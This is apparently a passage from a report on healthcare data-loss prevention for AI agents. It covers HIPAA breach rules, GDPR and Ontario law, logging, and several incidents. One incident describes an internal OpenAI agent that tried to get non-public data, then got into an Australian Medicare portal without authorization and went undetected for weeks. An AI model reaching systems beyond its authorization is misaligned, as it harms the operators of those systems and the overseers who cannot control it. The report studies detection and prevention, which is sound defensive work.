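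A hospital can meet these duties without DLP if it uses and documents other controls for the risks that its analysis identified. But *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices*, federal guidance that HHS wrote with industry experts, lists data protection and loss prevention among its ten practices and recommends DLP systems for medium-sized and large organizations. A law passed in 2021 gives hospitals a reason to follow this guidance, because it requires HHS, when setting a fine, to consider recognized security practices that a hospital can show it had in place for the previous 12 months.

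HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in January 2025, but the proposal has stalled. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) recounts that HHS was responding to a large rise in breaches affecting 500 or more people. The rule would require, among other things, a technology inventory, multifactor authentication, and real-time monitoring of system activity with alerts to staff. In the proposal's explanatory text, HHS said it expects an organization's risk analysis to cover AI tools, including what PHI they access and who gets their output.

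HHS had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule by May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government now classes the changes as a "long-term action", with completion projected for July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) stresses that such dates are only projections. In November 2026 the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of records software, was still objecting to parts of the proposal. Its *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) criticizes a requirement to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" because the proposal doesn't name any. The existing rule applies until HHS finishes the changes.

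HHS appears to have issued no 2026 guidance on how HIPAA applies to AI agents specifically, so hospitals have to work from general duties that HHS wrote with people and conventional software in mind.

### When a leak becomes a reportable breach

Under HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule, any use or disclosure of PHI that the Privacy Rule doesn't permit counts as a breach unless the hospital can demonstrate a low probability that someone compromised the data. The hospital's risk assessment must cover at least four factors:

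1. the nature and extent of the PHI, including the kinds of identifier and the chance of re-identification
2. who used the PHI or received it
3. whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it
4. how far the hospital has reduced the risk

Violating the minimum necessary standard can also be a breach. If an agent sends an insurer Ms. Reyes's whole chart when the task needed only a member number, the clinic has to assess the incident, even though the insurer was entitled to some of her data. The assessed risk will often be low, because the insurer must also protect PHI.

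The rule excludes some harmless mistakes, such as an accidental disclosure from one authorized person to another within the same organization. Much of the oversharing between agents in *AgentLeak* might fall under this exclusion if it happened inside one hospital. But the exclusion refers to people, and whether it applies to two pieces of software is untested. The rule is clearer about encrypted data. A hospital doesn't have to notify anyone if the PHI was encrypted to HHS's standard and nobody obtained the key.

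A hospital must notify patients affected by a breach without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 calendar days after discovering it. The breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of any employee counts, except the person who committed the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the hospital must also notify the news media there. If it affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital can wait to report to HHS until 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

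If a contractor acts under the hospital's control, the hospital's 60-day deadline to notify patients can start when the contractor discovers the leak. An independent contractor has up to 60 days to inform the hospital, which then has up to 60 more to notify patients. A patient could therefore wait 120 days to hear about a leak by an independent contractor's AI agent, unless the contract sets a shorter limit.

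An agent's leak can reach the 500-person threshold gradually, because each message may concern only one patient. If a faulty template sends 12 patients' summaries a day to the wrong place, the total reaches 504 on the 42nd day. A hospital that recorded each alarm as a separate one-person incident could miss that they were all part of one large breach with a single cause.

### One summary sent to an unapproved service

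Suppose the clinic asks an agent to translate Ms. Reyes's visit summary into Spanish. The agent sends the text to a free translation website that the clinic has no contract with. The summary includes her name, date of birth, blood pressure medication and past treatment for depression. On December 7, 2026, a detector in monitor-only mode records an alarm, but nobody reads it until January 11.

Translation was a proper purpose, but the website was acting on the clinic's behalf without a business associate agreement, so the disclosure wasn't permitted. The clinic must notify Ms. Reyes unless it can demonstrate a low probability that her data was compromised. The table shows the evidence it would need.

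| Factor | Evidence from the clinic | Evidence from the website |
|---|---|---|
| Nature and extent of the PHI | The full text of the tool call, including attachments and any retries | A copy of what it received, if the clinic's log is incomplete |
| Who received it | The exact address, the account, and the terms in force that day | The names of any other companies that processed the text |
| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | Network records showing whether the transfer finished | Access logs, and its settings for storage, human review and model training |
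| How far the clinic reduced the risk | Records showing when it blocked the site and that it searched for similar calls | Written confirmation that it deleted the text and all copies |

The most important record is the text of the agent's call. If the clinic's log shows only that the agent contacted the website, the clinic can't show that the agent sent just the summary. It may have to assume that the agent sent everything it had opened, which could be the whole chart. Without a record of what the agent read, the clinic can't set even that upper limit on the leak.

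The result depends heavily on what happened to the summary. If network records show that the connection failed before any text left the clinic, there was no disclosure. If the website's operator confirms in writing that it stored nothing and let no person see the summary, the clinic has a reasonable argument for low risk, though the name and diagnosis still weaken that argument. If the operator keeps submissions to train its models and doesn't answer the clinic's emails, the clinic should notify Ms. Reyes. The burden of proof is on the clinic, so it can't rely on a lack of evidence that anyone read the summary.

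The five-week delay also makes the deadline for notifying Ms. Reyes uncertain. If discovery happened when an employee read the alarm, the clinic has until March 12. If reasonable diligence would have led someone to read it on December 7, the deadline is February 5, and only 25 days remain. The clinic could argue that an alarm isn't knowledge of a breach, especially if only 2% of its alarms are correct. HHS could reply that a clinic that turns on a detector and reads none of its alarms isn't being diligent. The clinic would be safest working to the earlier date. If it deletes agent logs after 30 days, it has already lost the text it needs.

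### Europe and Ontario

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category, which an organization may process only under a listed exception, such as the one for care by people bound by professional secrecy. Under the GDPR, which has no list of 18 identifiers, data remain personal as long as someone could identify the patient by means that they are reasonably likely to use, so the message about the new accountant is clearly personal data.

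The GDPR's data minimization principle has no general exception for treatment. A European hospital may therefore violate the GDPR if its agent opens a patient's whole chart to book a visit, even if the agent discloses nothing. Researchers have measured such silent access in medical agents, and it is easier to challenge under this principle than under HIPAA's role-based approach.

A hospital must notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also notify patients if the risk is high. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, defines awareness as reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The hospital can therefore investigate briefly after an alarm, but it must also have measures to detect breaches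 promptly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to authorities only for high-risk breaches, so a hospital should check which version is in force.

Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act applies to "health information custodians", such as hospitals and doctors. The act uses "agent" to mean a person who acts on a custodian's behalf, which is not how this report uses the word. Custodians may not use or disclose more health information than is reasonably necessary, and the act defines "use" to include viewing. In 2020 the legislature passed a requirement for electronic audit logs that record who viewed which patient's information and when, but it left the start date to the government.

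| | US (HIPAA) | EU (GDPR) | Ontario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on reading for treatment | Access by role | Only what the purpose needs | Only what is reasonably necessary |
| Notice to the patient | Within 60 days, unless the hospital shows low risk | Without undue delay, if the risk is high | At the first reasonable opportunity |
| Notice to the regulator | With the patient's notice for 500 or more people; otherwise yearly | Within 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely | In listed cases, such as theft, a pattern of similar incidents or a significant breach |

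If the translation leak happened in all three places and staff confirmed it at 9 a.m. on December 7, a European hospital would have until 9 a.m. on December 10 to notify its data protection authority. The American clinic could wait until March 1, 2027 to report it to HHS. An Ontario clinic would have to notify Ms. Reyes promptly, even if it thought the risk was low.

The US may soon add a shorter deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that the federal cybersecurity agency sent its incident-reporting rule for final review on October 1. The 2022 law behind the rule gives organizations 72 hours to report a substantial incident, and the rule will define which organizations are covered. One summary sent to a translation website almost certainly wouldn't count as a substantial incident, but an intruder who used agents to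 copy a hospital's records might trigger both this deadline and HIPAA's.

### Inspection creates another copy

Logs that would help the clinic defend itself also put Ms. Reyes at risk, because a log with the full text of every tool call is another set of patient records, often read by more people than the original. Tahera and colleagues warn that identifiers can reappear in temporary exports, logs and monitoring dashboards even when a hospital started with an anonymized dataset. They recommend replacing identifiers with reversible tokens and keeping the key in an audited vault.

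HIPAA allows a hospital to inspect its own traffic because hospitals may use PHI for healthcare operations, which include compliance work. The minimum necessary standard still applies to those operations, so it is hard to justify an alert that shows a reviewer the whole chart when the matched sentence would be enough.

A hospital can reduce the conflict by keeping the full text only of messages that raise an alarm, encrypted and with restricted access. For every call, it could record the time, agent, task, patient, destination and names of the fields sent, along with a keyed hash of the text. If someone later produces the text, the hospital could use the hash to check that it matches what was sent.

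In the earlier example of a hospital with 100,000 messages a day, a perfect PHI detector with a recipient list raised 470 alarms a day. If the hospital kept the full text of only the flagged messages for 90 days, it would store 42,300 messages instead of 9 million. But it would have only the short record for the 30 leaks a day that the detector missed.

A hospital that uses an outside LLM judge needs a separate contract with the company that runs it. The company receives PHI on the hospital's behalf, which makes it a business associate. Without an agreement, every message containing PHI that the hospital sent for checking would be an impermissible disclosure. A hospital whose agents handle a few thousand patients a day could then pass the 500-person threshold within hours. The agreement should state how long the company keeps messages, whether it may train on them and which subcontractors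 process them. In Europe, the hospital would need a processor contract, plus a legal basis for the transfer if the data leave the European Economic Area.

Removing identifiers from text before an outside company's model checks it for leaks doesn't reliably avoid the need for a business associate agreement, because even a good detector often misses at least one identifier in a long letter. Running the model on the hospital's own hardware does avoid the need for an agreement, though the HIPAA Security Rule still applies to that system.

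A detector at the browser or model gateway also captures what employees type, so inspection can affect staff as well as patients. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his private messages. The court's criteria include whether the employer gave notice beforehand and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Checking an agent's outgoing tool calls is usually less intrusive than recording everything a nurse types to it.

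## Reported incidents in health systems

Public reports describe very few leaks of patient data by AI agents. Of the five cases here, only the Ontario case clearly involves an agent that moved patient data. In Australia, an agent broke into a health agency's website but apparently took no patient records. Patient files from two US hospitals were uploaded to outside AI tools, in at least one case by an employee. In the fifth case, a fault in Microsoft's software made a data loss prevention (DLP) policy fail.

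News stories and official letters about such incidents seldom describe the organization's DLP software. The judgments below about which method could have detected each leak are therefore based on how the methods work, not on investigators' findings.

### A transcription agent in Ontario

On September 23, 2024, physicians at an Ontario hospital met online to discuss patients with liver disease. Otter.ai, an AI transcription tool that the hospital hadn't approved, joined the meeting and recorded it. The account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital, explains how this happened:

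1. The physician had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organizer didn't remove him when he left. The invitation stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year.
2. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device, and the tool could read that calendar.
3. The tool followed the link in the invitation and recorded the meeting without notice.
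4. Afterwards it automatically emailed a summary, with access to the full transcript, to the people on the invitation list.

In *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, Scassa calls the tool the physician's AI agent and points out that it attended the meeting although he did not. The leaked data included the names, sex, diagnoses, medical notes and treatment of seven patients who were in the hospital at the time. It went first to Otter as audio and then by email to a list of 65 people.

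The email revealed the leak, and Scassa presumes that one or more recipients told the hospital. The hospital reported the breach to the commissioner on December 17, 85 days after the meeting. On the same day, it wrote to five of the seven patients; the other two had died.

The commissioner's letter doesn't mention data loss prevention (DLP), so it doesn't establish whether the hospital had any. Even if it did, DLP probably wasn't in the path when the data left. The physicians were speaking, so there was no text for a detector to inspect until a transcript existed, and by then it was on another company's servers.

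A mail gateway could have registered the summary only on its way back in, and only if the hospital scanned incoming mail as well as outgoing. Even then, the methods would have differed:

- Pattern matching would probably have found nothing. The commissioner's list of exposed data has no record numbers or other identifiers in a set format.
- Exact-data fingerprinting would have failed for the same reason, unless the hospital used names as a primary field. Transcription software also misspells names, which would then no longer match the patient table.
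- A classifier would very likely have marked at least one of the seven names, and an LLM judge would have recognized a clinical discussion. But hospital email is full of both.

The email's sender was suspicious, so a rule that flagged any message from an unapproved transcription service would have caught it without analyzing the summary. But the rule would have acted too late to keep the recording from Otter or to stop a copy from reaching the former physician's personal address.

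The hospital responded by blocking Otter and similar tools on its network. That probably wouldn't have stopped this recording, because the tool was working for someone outside the hospital. The commissioner recommended a virtual lobby, where the host has to admit each participant by hand. This seems the better control, provided the host checks the names.

Cleaning up the leak was harder than noticing it. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't reply. When the commissioner wrote in October 2025, 13 months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that Otter had deleted anything. The commissioner said the hospital should have sent Otter its own deletion request.

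### An outside agent in an Australian Medicare portal

Unlike in the usual case, the agent in the Australian case belonged to an outside company, and the health agency didn't know it was there. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI says its models accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June, during internal training and evaluation.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia,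 and retrieved both public and non-public material.

OpenAI described that material as aggregate health statistics and internal file names (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

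Accounts of the portal's contents conflict. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* describes them as non-sensitive statistics. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that the portal contained private information, though they agree that the agents didn't reach individuals' medical records. The first description better fits the portal's purpose.

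Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by August 12. On September 10 OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office and several security bodies learned of the intrusion nine days after the email.

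Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking "way too long". The deputy Liberal leader called it alarming that the government learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI (SBS News, *Jane Hume says 'we're missing the point' on OpenAI Medicare breach*, 2026).

This paragraph is again analysis, here of which detectors could have registered the incident. A table of spending by state and year contains no names, record numbers or diagnoses of individuals, so pattern matching, matching against a patient table and a classifier would not have raised an alert. If OpenAI's account is correct, that would have been the right result, because no PHI leaked. Document fingerprinting might have detected the non-public files, but only if Services Australia had indexed them and inspected the portal's responses to visitors.

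A canary would have suited this case better. Services Australia could have placed a fake file containing a unique value in the non-public area and set an alarm for any attempt to open it. Legitimate users of a public statistics portal have no reason to open such a file, so false alarms would be rare. However, the alarm would have missed an agent that opened only other files, and it might have missed one that only listed file names.

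OpenAI was better placed than Services Australia because it could record every tool call its agent made. The failed attempt at the first institute was a warning before the intrusion. A check that paused the agent after an attempt to get non-public data could have prevented what followed. The retrospective review used the same kind of record, but weeks later.

False alarms limit how sensitive such a review can be. In a review of 2 billion runs, software that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 10,000 would produce 200,000 false alarms. A hospital has far fewer agent logs to search, so it can use a more sensitive search than OpenAI could.

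### Patient files uploaded at two US hospitals

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore told 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded a spreadsheet with their data to an unapproved AI tool. The leak came from a member of staff rather than an agent (Colon, 2026, *Johns Hopkins data exposure caused by employee using unauthorized AI tool*; Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). However, an agent with a file-upload tool could send the same spreadsheet to the same AI tool.

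An unsigned local news article, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), has the fullest list of what the spreadsheet may have contained: names, medical record numbers, account numbers, dates of admission and treatment, departments, medications and the names of healthcare providers. The article also says that the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers, as does the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 in *馬里蘭州約翰霍普金斯醫院員工誤用AI工具，導致逾3000名病人個資外洩* (2026).

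Johns Hopkins discovered the upload during an internal review. It had the employee delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the company behind the tool to delete the data too. The upload date isn't public, but the spreadsheet covered May to September 2026, so the upload presumably happened on or after September 1. Redacción Médica's *Ojo con lo que subes a la IA* (2026) reports that patients heard in the week before October 27, which was probably less than eight weeks after the upload.

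A rule for Social Security numbers would have missed this file at any threshold, because the file contained none. Exact-data fingerprinting would have worked well, because the spreadsheet paired thousands of record numbers with names. Even if a tenth of the patients had been missing from the hospital's table, about 2,860 rows would still have matched. Count thresholds work badly when an agent leaks one patient at a time, but they don't prevent detection of a file this large.

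A pattern for record numbers might have missed the spreadsheet. Suppose the rule counts a number only if the keyword "MRN" appears within 300 characters of it, each row takes up 150 characters, and the keyword appears only in the column heading. Only the first two of the 3,182 rows would then match. A rule that requires five matches would miss the spreadsheet unless the software applies a column's heading to every cell below it. Hospitals can test this in minutes with a made-up file.

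These methods work only if a detector checks the file at the point where it leaves. A browser or laptop check could have inspected the upload if the employee used a hospital computer. On a personal device, the hospital's best chance to detect the leak would have come earlier, when the employee exported or copied the spreadsheet. If a server-based agent had sent the file, the hospital would have needed a check on the agent's tool call instead.

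Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, reported that a research file was uploaded to an external AI platform on May 25, 2026, during a study that its ethics board had approved. The file may have contained medical record numbers, dates of birth and limited clinical information about orthopedic care, but it contained no Social Security numbers. A detection rule that searched only for Social Security numbers would therefore have missed it. The notice appeared on July 27, 63 days after the upload.

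The notice lists no patient names among the data involved. If the file had none, a fingerprinting rule that required a record number and the matching surname would have missed every row. A rule that also accepted the date of birth in place of the surname could have caught them, as long as dates had the same format in the file and the patient table. Researchers often remove names before they share a file, so a hospital that wants to catch research data should probably use the second rule.

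### A DLP policy that stopped working in Copilot

In early 2026, a data loss prevention (DLP) policy failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search and summarize a user's email and files. Organizations had set the policy to keep Copilot from processing emails labeled confidential, but Copilot Chat summarized some of them anyway. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault. The fault was in a general office product, not at a particular hospital, but any hospital that relies on such a policy has the same weakness.

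Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's explanation that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up labeled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. Customers first reported the problem on January 21, and Microsoft's service advisory is dated February 3.

The advisory drew little attention. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the advisory's first version described Copilot as "improperly summarizing email messages", which gave administrators little reason to suspect a failed DLP policy. The news site BleepingComputer reported the fault two weeks later. Microsoft then said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential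 Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

Microsoft said in its defense that nobody saw information they weren't already authorized to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) objects that this misses the purpose of the labels. Both points have some merit. Showing a nurse a summary of an email that nurse sent doesn't disclose it to a stranger. But the organization had decided that an AI system shouldn't process the email at all, so the fault is closer to an agent reading more than it should than to a leak.

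This case provides almost no evidence about how well pattern matching, fingerprinting or classifiers work, because the policy depended on a label and not on the text. Better detection of diagnoses wouldn't have helped. An administrator could test the policy itself by putting a labeled email with a canary in each folder and asking Copilot about it every day. If a canary appeared in a reply, the policy had failed. The test would need to cover every folder, because a test of just the inbox would have passed throughout the fault. Four folders and two labels would take only eight test emails.

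### Where the time went

The table counts days from the event, except for Copilot, where it counts from the first customer report because the fault may have begun earlier.

| Case | First noticed by | Time until noticed | Time until others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Probably an email recipient | Not stated; the email followed the meeting | 85 days (commissioner and patients) |
| Australia | OpenAI | At most 54 days | 83 days (email to Services Australia) |
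| Johns Hopkins | Internal review | Not stated | Less than eight weeks (patients) |
| Loma Linda | Not stated | Not stated | 63 days (public notice) |
| Copilot | Customers | Unknown | 13 days (Microsoft's advisory) |

A faster detector would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others. In Australia, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the intrusion, and another 29 passed before it sent the email. Immediate detection could have removed the first delay but not the second. In Ontario, the email exposed the leak soon after the meeting, so most of the 85 days were probably spent on investigation and paperwork.

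Long delays in discovering a leak don't necessarily break the law, because the deadlines for notifying patients and regulators often run from discovery. They still matter to patients, because a request to delete an uploaded file is more effective on the first day than after two months, when the company that received the file may have copied it to backups or used it for training.

### Leaks that never become case reports

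An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognizes it as a leak and tells someone outside the organization. The cases above left obvious traces, such as an email to 65 people or a spreadsheet of 3,182 patients. One unnecessary diagnosis in an agent's message to an insurer is much harder to notice. If the agent only reads the diagnosis and doesn't pass it on, there is no recipient who could complain.

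Even a thorough investigation may not find everything, so a lack of reports doesn't show that nothing else happened. The Ontario hospital said that, to the best of its knowledge, Otter had accessed only one of the hospital's meeting invitations in the former physician's calendar, but it couldn't check directly because the calendar was personal. OpenAI's search found more cases after the Medicare disclosure, including one in early October involving a New South Wales fire-history service.

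Case reports include only leaks that someone found, so they can't be used to calculate recall, which depends on the number of leaks nobody found. They also make detection look faster than it is, because a leak that stays hidden for three years isn't counted in the average detection time until someone discovers it.

A hospital can estimate its own hidden leaks by searching for them in two separate ways. Suppose its DLP system correctly flags 30 leaks in a month. Auditors who don't look at those alarms find 20 leaks in the same month's messages, and only 6 of them are among the 30. The DLP system therefore caught 6 of the auditors' 20, or 30%, which suggests a total of

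30 / 0.30 = 100 leaks

The estimate assumes that the two searches miss leaks independently. If the auditors, like the DLP system, overlook reworded diagnoses, the true total is higher than estimated and the DLP system's recall is lower. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate is rough because the two searches found only six leaks in common.

Successful blocks are also missing from the public record, because a hospital usually has no breach to report when DLP stops an email before it leaves. For example, agents at a hospital without DLP might try to send 10 messages that would leak patient data, and all 10 would get out. At another hospital, agents might try to send 100 such messages, and DLP might block 90. If people notice four of the leaks that escape at each hospital, both will have four public incidents, even though DLP stopped 90% of the leaks at the second. Vendors could publish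 counts of blocked messages, but these would mean little unless someone had also checked how many were false alarms.
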